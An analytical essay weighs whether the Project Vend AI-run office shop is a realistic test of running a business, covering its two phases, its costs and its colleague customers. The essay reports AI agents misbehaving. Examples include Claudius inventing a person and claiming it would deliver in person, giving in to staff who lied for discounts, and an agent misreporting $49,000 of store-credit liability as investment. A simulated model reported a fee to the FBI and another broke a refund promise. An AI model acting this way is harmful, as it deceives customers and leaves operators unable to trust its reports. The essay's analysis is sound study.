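# How far an AI-run office shop stands in for a real business

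## What was the office shop, and what does it mean to ask whether it was realistic?

Project Vend is an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop for its staff. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as web search or a messaging program. Anthropic set up the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, and the shop was operating in Anthropic's San Francisco office by early 2025. The shop lost money in its first phase. In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, it had newer models, better tools and more sites, and weekly losses became rare.

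People have since cited the office shop as evidence in the broader debate over whether AI can run a business. Whether it is good evidence depends on which kind of business they mean and how closely the shop resembled it.

### The fridge and the people around it

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report on the project's first phase. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* article about the company, places it in the staff lunchroom, next to a buffet of drinks. When Lewis-Kraus first visited, in May 2025, the fridge held Japanese cider and a bag of mouldering potatoes. The customers were Anthropic's employees. They requested goods and complained about late ones over Slack, the messaging program the company uses internally, and could pay through the payment app Venmo.

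Claudius got its instructions from a system prompt, the text a model receives before any conversation begins. According to the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also specified that each slot in the machine held about ten items, and that Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical labour but answered questions for free. Claudius was allowed to sell more than snacks and drinks.

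Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so Claudius also kept notes on balances and expected cash flow and looked them up later. Andon Labs employees did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, and stood in for the wholesalers. Claudius had an email tool for ordering from suppliers, but the tool could not send real email. The messages went to Andon Labs, and nothing in the setup revealed this to the model. Anthropic supplied the room and the customers. As the shop's hosts, the two companies housed it, staffed it and paid for it.

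### Phase one: a month of losses

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month and failed to make money. It did some of the work well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities when a customer asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it announced a pre-order service for unusual goods after an employee proposed the idea.

Claudius priced goods poorly. An employee asked, half as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Lewis-Kraus puts the loss at 17 per cent of net worth on a single day in April. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind. It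 raised a price because of high demand only once, on a citrus fruit that went from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist, and staff talked it into discounts and gifts.

The strangest failure had little to do with trade. On 31 March Claudius cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic could not explain what set this off. It concluded from the month as a whole that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

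By late August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven of these machines at AI companies and firms close to the industry, with more than 500 users and more than $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from people. Andon Labs had used six language models by then, so the first result was not limited to one model or one office. The customers at these offices were probably much alike, though.

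### Phase two: more tools, more agents, fewer losses

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, was a better-run business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the old model, though Anthropic had trained neither to keep a shop and had added no new defences against manipulation. Anthropic also gave Claudius software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius could send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. It still could not pay for stock itself and had to go through a person for every purchase.

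Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set sales targets and decided whether to approve Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. As the phase went on, the business largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin.

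The reasons for the shop's improvement are less clear. Anthropic gave much of the credit to new prompts that made Claudius check cost and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, but made both more realistic. Anthropic thought much less of the CEO, Seymour Cash, and suspected that the shop had begun to make money in spite of it. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash also approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

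No one can now separate these causes, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and number of agents in overlapping steps. It acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two phases. Its profit chart also combines all the locations. The chart is good evidence that the setup as a whole did better business in late 2025 than in early 2025. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the newer models, or whether London did as well as San Francisco.

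### What Anthropic wanted to learn

Anthropic argued in its first report that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. Andon Labs had already built a test of this called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The office shop moved the test from simulated trade to physical goods and live customers. A newer version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of about $15,500 over five runs.

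Anthropic regarded a small in-office business as a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Because the business was fairly simple, Anthropic reasoned, failure would suggest that "vibe management" would not soon follow "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling a model in plain words what one wants. Success would suggest ways for existing businesses to grow faster or for new business models to emerge, and it would raise questions about lost jobs.

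The shop failed, but Anthropic still wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". The test measured only present ability, and Anthropic expected better tools and more capable models to fix many of the faults it exposed. It also expected that in some cases an AI would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost. Phase two partly supported these expectations. However, the forecast depended on Anthropic's explanation of why Claudius had failed, and anyone who doubted that explanation could draw a different conclusion from the same month of losses.

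By June 2026 the favourable reading had become stronger. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a conference of chief operating officers that he did not think humans could do much better than the office machine now did. He estimated that AI could replace a vending company now, a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and health care in perhaps five. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports these remarks. It also reports his admission that AI agents do better the simpler the operation is, and that a store or a café is messier. Petersson runs the company that built the shops, so his enthusiasm is unsurprising. His estimates place the office shop and Walmart on one scale, a few years apart.

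People have had doubts about the shop since the first report. In *Project Vend*, a blog post named after the report it discusses, Willison asked whether Anthropic's staff would refrain from tricking the machine. Andon Labs acknowledged that office workers' daily attempts to fool its agents might "sacrifice some realism", but thought this was worthwhile because the attempts exposed safety problems. Neither side said what the shop would have to resemble to count as realistic.

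### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who study tests divide realism into several kinds of validity. Three matter for the shop, and a test can have one while lacking another.

Ecological validity is how closely the conditions of a test match those of the setting it is meant to describe. The office shop's suppliers, for example, differed from those of a real business. When Claudius wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs answered, whereas an ordinary shopkeeper writes to firms that have their own terms and their own reasons for refusing an order.

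External validity is whether a finding holds for people, places, times or systems other than those tested. In the summer of 2025, the finding that AI agents make no real profit from an office shop held for all of Andon Labs' machines. By the end of the year, it no longer held at Anthropic. The shop was still in a lunchroom, but the system had changed, and the finding about the old system did not apply to the new one.

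Construct validity is whether a test measures what its testers say it measures, which here is the ability to run a business. Clothius found a way to sell some kinds of tungsten cube at a profit, and this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes in-house. Profit on the cubes went up, but the agent's skill need not have changed. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogue between AI buyers and sellers, argues that the environment in such simulations helps create the behaviour that evaluators later attribute to the agent. The same concern applies to a physical shop, since its host helped shape most of the environment.

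Weak construct validity is common in AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The office shop was unusually good by that standard, since people paid for the goods and ate them. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one consideration within construct validity, but it helps to separate the two for the shop, because a lifelike setting does not prevent the laser-etching problem. If a benefactor bought a machine for a shop on a real street, that shop's accounts would also look better than they should.

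They first advise test-makers to define the quality under test, state which aspects of it the test leaves out, and measure its components separately. Anthropic never settled on one definition. Its first report was about working for long periods without intervention and managing economic resources. In its second, Anthropic called the project a free-form experiment on complex real-world tasks, and ended by saying that AI agents were on the cusp of "running a business by themselves".

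That last phrase is the most demanding of these descriptions and the most widely repeated. One name for it is business autonomy, which is an agent's ability to keep a business going, including its money, contracts and legal duties, without people making its decisions or rescuing it. Setting sensible prices is only one part of this. An agent could price every item in a shop correctly while someone else signed the lease and covered the shortfall at the end of the month.

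### Realistic compared with what?

Ecological validity once had a much narrower meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s, used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and an object in the world. For instance, the size of an object's image on the retina is a cue to the object's distance. If small images nearly always came from distant objects, the correlation would be strong and the cue would have high ecological validity. Brunswik used the term to describe a creature's surroundings, not to judge experiments.

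Brunswik had a separate idea for experiments, which he called representative design. Psychologists already sampled people carefully from the population they wanted to describe. He wanted them to sample situations as well, from a target environment they had specified beforehand. Later writers treated the two ideas as one. Schmuckler's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Ecological Validity*, defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research setting reflects real-world environments or supports conclusions about them.

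Schmuckler accepts the drift itself, since concepts develop as people argue about them. But he objects that researchers use the term superficially, to meet a formality in their own work or to attack someone else's. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) are more critical in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. They argue that "the real world" has no agreed meaning, so telling researchers to make an experiment more like it gives them no guidance.

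Holleman and colleagues illustrate this with a quarrel from 1899. Edward Thorndike had shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed how long they took to get out. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying any concrete fault in them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike, because Mills never said what natural behaviour in a cat would be.

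Anthropic could give a critic of the lunchroom shop the same reply. Every shop is peculiar in some way. A hospital kiosk has customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, and a museum shop may survive on a subsidy, yet both are real shops. A critic who only calls Claudius's fridge unrealistic repeats Mills's mistake. Holleman and colleagues propose naming the particular setting of interest and describing its conditions, after which, they believe, the phrase "ecological validity" could become superfluous. That goes a little far, since a short name for the match between a test and its target is useful. But they are right to ask for a specific target, because how realistic the shop is depends on which one is chosen. The office shop is very nearly the same as a snack service that a large employer provides for its staff, but it bears only a slight resemblance to Walmart.

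Andon Labs' own tests show how much depends on the choice. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The ventures on the benchmark's page in December 2026 included one offering same-day funeral programmes, which had made two sales and lost $503, and another called Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177. These losses do not contradict the large balances in the simulated vending business, because the two tests put models in different settings. Readers can infer little about one result from the other without an explanation of how the settings are related.

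The benchmark for the office shop here is a small independent retailer, with one shop or a few and no parent company to cover its losses. It buys from ordinary suppliers, sells to whoever comes in, and competes with other sellers nearby or online. Its sales must pay for wages, rent, tax and the cost of complying with the law. This is probably close to what most people picture when they hear that an AI has run a shop. It is also a fair setting in which to look for business autonomy, because the owner alone bears the consequences of a bad decision.

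The office shop differed from a retailer of this kind in five respects.

| Respect | Office shop | Small independent retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and scale | A few small sites inside offices, with a host that paid for much of what surrounded them | Takings must cover rent, wages, equipment and all other costs |
| Customers | Mainly Anthropic's own employees, who could message the agent over Slack | Mostly strangers, who pay the marked price or leave |
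| Rivals | No competing seller in the office, though a staff fridge held free drinks | Other shops and online sellers |
| Law and tax | The host handled legal and tax duties | The owner handles them and answers for mistakes |
| Human help | People restocked the shop, approved purchases and stepped in when the agent got into difficulty | The owner and paid staff do the work, and outside help costs money |

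## Would the shop have made money if it had paid all its own costs?

The shop would have lost money in its first months, since it did so even with free help, and quite possibly would not have made a profit in its good months either. Anthropic and Andon Labs have not published the figures needed to settle this, and much depends on what counts as profit.

Trading margin is the sale price minus what the goods cost. If Claudius buys a stress ball for $6 and sells it for $10, the trading margin is $4, or 40 per cent of the price. Full-cost profit is what remains after the shop also pays a market price for everything else it uses, including restocking labour, floor space and the computing that runs the agent. If these other costs exceed its total trading margin, the shop loses money even if it earns a good margin on every item.

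Anthropic published its second-phase results as charts of weekly profit and margin by product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. The branded stress ball earned a margin of more than 40 per cent, while branded hats sold at a loss of 50 per cent. Anthropic does not define profit for either chart. The product figures look like trading margins, since it would be hard to divide a computing bill among individual products. The weekly figures may also include some labour charges, which would put them between trading margin and full-cost profit.

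### Who paid for what

The shop clearly paid for its goods out of its own balance.

Labour costs are harder to assess because neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs gives the rate, the hours or the total. The phase-one prompt mentioned an hourly fee, but the version Anthropic published has a placeholder instead of the amount. Andon Labs describes its help with ordering and restocking only as available "for a fee". The fee may have been close to a market wage, or a nominal amount meant to discourage the agent from making needless requests.

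| Input | Who paid | What the companies have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Shop | Purchases came out of its balance |
| Restocking labour | Shop, at least on paper | An hourly fee of unknown size |
| Advice from Andon Labs | Host | Free under the phase-one prompt |
| Space | Host | Anthropic provided it |
| Hardware, software and engineering | Host | Andon Labs built them; no charge to the shop reported |
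| Laser etching machine | Host | Andon Labs bought it |
| Power | Unknown | Nothing |
| Computing | Unknown | Nothing about who paid |
| Insurance and bookkeeping | Unknown | Nothing |
| Tax | Unknown | No charge to the shop reported |

The free space saved the shop more than rent. The shop was in a lunchroom behind a staffed front desk, so it also avoided part of what a street retailer spends on security and insurance. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' two founders, Petersson recalls that they doubted a machine in a public place would work, because people would vandalise it. They offered the idea to Anthropic, already a customer, and Anthropic gave them room.

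Engineering is the hardest cost to assign fairly. Petersson says the first version took about three days, because Andon Labs reused most of the code from its simulation. Later versions took far more work, including a redesign to handle many orders at once. An independent shopkeeper would license her till software from a developer who spreads the cost over thousands of shops. Andon Labs also reused its agent, first at other companies' offices and later in its own store and café, so charging one shop for all the engineering would overstate that shop's costs. The shop should instead be charged the price of a licence for such an agent, but that price is unknown.

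The laser etching machine is a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it cost $3,000 and raised the margin on each tungsten cube by $20. The shop would have to sell 150 engraved cubes to recover the cost of the machine. Anyone who credits Clothius with a profit on the cubes needs to do a calculation like this first.

### A month with the bills included

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of one month's trading margin. In a message printed in Anthropic's second report, Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208 per cent of target. The target was therefore about $197 a day, or about $4,127 over 21 working days. Seymour Cash also forbade prices below a 50 per cent margin. If the shop met its revenue target and every sale had exactly that margin, its trading margin for the month was about $2,063.

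| Line | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $4,127 | Assumes the shop exactly met its daily target |
| Cost of goods | −$2,063 | Assumes a 50 per cent margin on every sale |
| Restocking labour | −$630 | Assumed: one hour each working day at $30 |
| Computing | −$600 | Assumed |
| Space | −$500 | Assumed |
| Insurance and bookkeeping | −$400 | Assumed |
| Result | −$67 | Before tax, power, software and equipment |

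On these assumptions the shop loses about $67. The $30 an hour for labour is a guess, because the published prompt omits the hourly rate. At $25 an hour the shop would make $38, and it would break even at just under $27.

The sales figure is probably too high. It is based on a target rather than actual sales, and Seymour Cash was celebrating a day when sales were double that target. By late August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had averaged about $2,000 each in total sales. The account assumes that one business sold twice that every month, though it may have had more than one machine by then. If sales were half as high and the other charges stayed the same, the monthly loss would be about $1,100. The margin may also be too high. Seymour Cash set it as a rule, which the shop may not always have followed, and the shop also gave refunds and store credit. With the original sales figure and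 an average margin of 40 per cent, the monthly loss would be about $480.

The computing charge may be too high. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for all the text the shop's agents read and write. According to Andon Labs, a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during one simulated year of Vending-Bench 2. Willison lists the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from December 2026 as $20 per million output tokens, twice the earlier rate. At that price, the output would cost roughly $100 to $170 a month, not counting the text the model reads. Claudius ran on other models at other prices, so this is only a rough comparison. With computing at $170 and everything else unchanged, the account shows a profit of about $360.

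Unlike in the simulation, however, customers messaged the office shop throughout the day, and by late 2025 it had three agents, two of which talked to each other at night. One of their exchanges lasted nearly 13 hours by the agents' own count. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Latent Space that it was annoying to wake up and find they had been "burning tokens". The interviewers replied that the shop was now profitable, but nobody said whether that profit was before or after the cost of the tokens.

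The shop's profit depends more on sales than on computing costs. With half the sales assumed in the account, it would lose about $500 a month even if computing were free. The shop could have made a profit after paying all its own costs in late 2025, but only with sales well above the average for Andon Labs' machines up to August.

### The agent as its own bookkeeper

Anyone replacing these assumptions with the agents' own figures would have to check those figures first. In one message, Seymour Cash gave the quarter's revenue target as $15,000, revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, so Cash was off by $63.55. That is tiny compared with the target but almost as large as the whole loss in the worked account. The error does not discredit Anthropic's charts, which may not depend on an agent's subtraction.

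Agents may also be poor judges of their own running costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents had to predict how many tokens they would use before they started a task. They systematically underestimated both the tokens they would read and the tokens they would write. The result may not carry over exactly to shopkeeping, but an agent that sets its own computing budget could easily set it too low.

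An agent at another Andon Labs deployment made a much worse accounting mistake than a subtraction error. It ran a "Happy Hour" and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It later reported a balance of about $1,001 and described the customer's money as an investment that was keeping the business from bankruptcy. But the shop still owed the customer nearly $49,000 in unspent credit, so it was deeply insolvent even though its cash had gone up.

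The phase-two office shop took payments in advance, so it could take in a lot of cash in a week simply because many people had paid for things that had not arrived. A bookkeeper would record those payments as something the shop owes until the goods were delivered.

### What tiny volume does to the result

The phase-one result depends heavily on one product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* gives a starting sum of $1,000 and a final sum of under $800. Gadget Review is a weak source and may have read its figures off the same chart, but they give a sense of scale. If the shop was worth between $800 and $1,000 on the morning of the tungsten sale, the 17 per cent drop that Lewis-Kraus reported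 was between $136 and $170, compared with a loss of a little over $200 for the entire period.

So most of the loss may have happened in one day. Claudius was still at fault, since a shopkeeper who quotes prices without checking costs will lose money on other products too. But the size of the loss also depended on how many people at Anthropic happened to want a metal cube that spring. In a shop with thousands of sales a month, the fad would have had little effect on the balance. The behaviour Anthropic recorded, such as the unchecked quotes and the discounts that came back within days, is better evidence of poor shopkeeping than the final balance.

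Fixed costs, which stay the same however much a shop sells, also take a larger share of sales when volume is small. In the worked account, computing, space, insurance and bookkeeping come to $1,500, more than a third of sales. If sales and labour both doubled, the loss of $67 would become a profit of nearly $1,400, even if the agent priced and ordered exactly as before. Free inputs helped Claudius, but on a full-cost basis the shop's small size hurt its results.

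In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents at a larger scale and charged them for more kinds of expense. In their simulation, one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Demand follows six months of sales records from a real vending company. Each restocking visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, each machine costs 4 yuan a day in rent, and goods in the warehouse incur a small daily charge. The researchers chose these costs and the profit margins, so the amounts earned are weak evidence about any real company.

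In all 15 runs, by five language models, the agents covered those charges and still ended with more money than they started with. A simple program that followed standard stock-control rules finished with about 211,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with an average of about 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

Restocking costs can wipe out a shop's trading margin. In a simulation, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to restock a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits, and the second visit, which added four items, cost 35 yuan, so the trip lost money even if every sale was profitable. Over the whole simulation the agent's gross profit rose, but extra spending on visits and storage offset most of the gain. Claudius made the same kind of decision whenever it asked Andon Labs to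 restock the fridge, but nobody can tell how well it chose without knowing the hourly fee.

Shi and colleagues exclude computing costs from the agents' final wealth and report them separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's computing cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its gain was only 2.9 times as large, so DeepSeek gained far more per dollar of computing. An owner should still prefer GPT-6.1 Sol in this setting. The reported ratios imply a computing bill of roughly $240 per run for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek. At about seven yuan to the dollar, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 1,700 yuan more and earned about 175,000 yuan more. Its computing bill was around $2 per machine per month. Chatting with customers, which these agents did not do, would have raised the cost, but computing can be a minor expense when a business spreads it over 20 machines.

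A tiny shop also avoids some of the harder parts of retail, such as managing working capital, the money a business has tied up between paying for stock and being paid for it. The phase-one prompt instructed Claudius not to order far more than its storeroom could hold, which was about 30 of each product. In phase two, customers who paid in advance financed their own special orders. An independent retailer more often pays for a season's stock in advance or persuades a supplier to wait for payment. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes Claudius obtaining credit from a supplier or negotiating a lower price for a bulk order.

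The limit on order size probably protected Claudius from overstocking. In one *AutoVend* run, an agent using the model Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including some that had stopped selling. It ordered another 80 units of one such product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. A shop with a fridge and a small storeroom has no space for that much stock. Vending-Bench 2 tests dealings with suppliers more severely than the physical shop did, and on this one point it is closer to ordinary retail. Its simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices, switch terms and go out of business. Andon Labs reports that the best models there find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for other suppliers.

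### When someone else covers the loss

A shopkeeper who runs out of money and credit has to close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned enterprises in socialist economies, which could stay open because the government usually covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he discussed this as a soft budget constraint, the position of an organisation that expects someone else to cover its losses. Even before any rescue takes place, managers who expect one have less reason to bargain over prices or turn down a doubtful investment.

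From the outside, the office shop was in this position, since its hosts could keep it open however much it lost. But the idea may not explain Claudius's conduct. Its prompt included the bankruptcy rule, and the published instructions contained no promise of a rescue. In Kornai's account, a manager spends freely because the manager gains from the spending and someone else bears the losses. Claudius had no salary, savings or career at stake, so it had no comparable reason to give away a tungsten cube. Anthropic's explanation, that training its models to be helpful made them too eager to please, fits the facts with fewer assumptions.

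The simulations also suggest that a hard constraint does not produce discipline by itself. Petersson told Latent Space about an early run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to stop trading and save its remaining money. The simulation kept charging $2 a day for the machine, and the model reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but never paid it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. Neither model stood to gain or lose anything itself, so the difference in their behavior probably owes more to training than to who bore the loss.

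One incident does look like a soft budget constraint, because the Happy Hour agent turned to its host, Andon Labs, for rescue and received it. When someone asked the agent about its finances, it calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It then wrote to Andon Labs to ask whether it should revise the orders to avoid insolvency, and the exchange ended with the agent cancelling them. But there is no sign that it had made the offers because it expected a rescue.

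Researchers could easily design a direct test. Two copies of the same agent could run identical shops, one told that the host would cover any loss and the other that it would not, and researchers could compare their prices and purchases. Anthropic's reports include no such comparison. The question may matter more as agents keep better notes, because an agent that had recorded several rescues could come to expect another, even if it had been told it could go bankrupt.

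Absorbing losses changes which businesses survive, even if it never affects the agent's motives. The charges in the worked account come to $2,130 a month. A shop that began with $1,000 and had almost no trading margin would have run out of money in about two weeks. Claudius would have closed before the end of March 2025, with no profitable autumn to report. Instead, its hosts kept it open, improved it and expanded it to other cities because employees there wanted shops too. Anthropic itself joked that the business might not be ready for international expansion, since it could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

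Many human businesses lose money at first. Their owners live on savings, work without pay or persuade investors to wait, so early losses alone do not make the office shop unrealistic. But owners and investors usually want their money back, and they stop paying when they lose hope of getting it. Anthropic and Andon Labs were paying for research. Petersson says that Andon Labs chooses projects partly by asking what would be fun, and he thought a physical shop might also be scientifically useful. That is a reasonable way to spend a research budget, but it means that the shop did not have to make money to stay open. The later profits are therefore evidence of what the improved system could do, but much weaker evidence that an AI-run shop could have covered its own costs up to that point.

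Andon Labs kept a similar safety net at its later San Francisco store, where it employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). That protects the workers, and few people would want a stricter experiment at their expense. A host could set a hard limit on losses more safely by setting aside enough money for wages and closing the shop when the rest ran out. Vending-Bench 2 has a similar rule that ends a run early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. But the fee is only $2 a day, or about $60 a month, compared with the $500 assumed for a corner of Anthropic's lunchroom.

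## What does it change that the customers were colleagues?

Anthropic's staff were eager buyers, which raised sales, and they told Claudius what they wanted, so it had little trouble finding demand. They also lied to it for fun, which few customers of a street shop would bother to do, and these tricks cut what the shop earned on those sales. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

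### Demand that walked up to the fridge

The owner of a new street shop has to guess what passers-by might buy, pay for stock before anyone has asked for it, and attract customers. Claudius could skip most of this because its customers worked in the building, ate lunch beside the fridge and could message it at any hour. When they wanted something it didn't stock, they told it, often naming the brand.

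A customer suggested the best business idea of the first phase, the pre-order service that Claudius announced as its "Custom Concierge". Pre-orders remove the main risk of stocking odd items, which is that nobody will buy them. Anthropic lists the service among the things Claudius did well, under adapting to users. Claudius deserves credit for acting on the suggestion, but an independent retailer would usually have to come up with the idea alone.

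The Irn-Bru offer was even easier to handle. The employee named the product, the quantity and a price of $100, nearly seven times what the six-pack cost online. Claudius only had to look up the cost and accept, and it would have made $85 before delivery. Missing that sale is hard to excuse, although such a high offer may not have been serious in an office where many people played pranks, and Claudius did not yet have payment links to collect the money first.

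Demand for the tungsten cubes came from an office joke. TIME, which Anthropic briefed before publishing its first report, describes the cubes as an office meme and reports that Claudius ordered about 40. Staff now use them as paperweights. If the 17 per cent fall in the shop's net worth came entirely from those 40 cubes, Claudius lost roughly $4 on each. Colleagues who bought a cube because it was funny would probably have paid $4 more.

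Some of these customers paid high prices. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* quotes an employee asking why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, which works out to $125 a kilogram. This is only one complaint, but it fits a picture of customers who could afford to be careless about prices. They were presumably well paid, and they had a personal interest in their own employer's experiment.

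Branded goods may have had an even more captive market. Lewis-Kraus writes that Anthropic's secrecy extends to a near-total ban on company merchandise, which employees of technology firms normally expect to be given. The shop's most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, which had a margin of more than 40 per cent. If staff could hardly get the company's logo on anything elsewhere, that margin was due partly to scarcity and partly to Clothius's skill.

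An AI shopkeeper can attract curious buyers outside an office too. At the café that Andon Labs opened in 2026, a customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But curiosity does not always bring in customers, and Andon Labs' street store had none when a reporter visited that September, according to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In the lunchroom, people came for the free drinks whether or not they cared about the shop.

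### Lying to the shopkeeper for fun

These colleagues began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Anthropic conceded that they were "not entirely typical customers". Claudius refused their requests for dangerous goods, including methamphetamine, broadswords and flails, but gave in to requests for discounts.

Employees made up discount codes, and one worker got 100 per cent off. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that other staff would complain it was unfair that a colleague had a code and they did not, and that Claudius too often gave in.

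Claudius also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers, so it was in effect a price cut for everybody. On an item that cost the shop $5 and sold for $10, the discount would have cut the margin from $5 to $2.50. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The employee was trying to help, so trickery alone doesn't explain why the discounts returned.

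Other attempts relied on claims that Claudius could have checked. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's models to find their faults (the Frontier Red Team), told CBS News that a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that Claudius had already promised a discount. The shop lost about that much in its entire first month. In phase two, staff voted on a name for the new CEO agent, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. People later restored Seymour Cash as CEO.

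The vote cost the shop nothing, but Claudius made the same mistake as with the $200 discount, accepting one person's account of something that its records should have shown. Staff also tried to buy gold bars below their market value to profit from the difference. Gold is easy to resell, so a cheap bar is closer to what a real fraudster would want than a free bag of crisps taken as a joke.

The employees risked little by playing these tricks. In an ordinary shop, a customer who invents a promise to get $200 off may be committing fraud, and may at least be asked to leave. Anthropic welcomed such tricks because they exposed flaws. The employees also had no human shopkeeper to feel sorry for, whereas most people would hesitate to cheat a colleague who ran the office snack bar and had to make up the loss. Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than it would expect of a human manager, but the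 employees would probably have treated a human manager more kindly.

The same playfulness led staff to invent discount codes and to order tungsten cubes. More serious customers would have cheated Claudius less but might also have bought less, so it would be a mistake to correct for the playfulness by imagining the same shop without the tricks.

### Did Claudius improve, or did the staff get bored?

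In phase two, discounts fell by 80 per cent and giveaways halved. A better agent could explain this, but so could better procedures, since Anthropic had written stronger prompts against unwise discounts and required Seymour Cash's approval for financial decisions. Customers may also have stopped asking. Anthropic itself suggests this, writing that its staff "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals", largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

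Readers cannot separate these causes using the published figures, because Anthropic counted the discounts customers got and not the ones they asked for. Suppose employees asked for 100 discounts in one month and got 50. If they asked for 20 in a later month and got 10, discounts would have dropped by 80 per cent even though the agent was just as easy to persuade.

Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly eight in every nine. Claudius may have turned away the worst requests before they reached Cash, but a supervisor that approves such a large share is a weak check.

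The fall in discounts may not have saved money, because refunds and store credits rose. Anthropic reports only the proportions by which the number of concessions changed, not the number or value of each kind. The following amounts are invented, but the number of concessions changes in those proportions.

| Concession | Before Seymour Cash | After Seymour Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 at $3 = $300 | 20 at $3 = $60 |
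| Free items | 20 at $5 = $100 | 10 at $5 = $50 |
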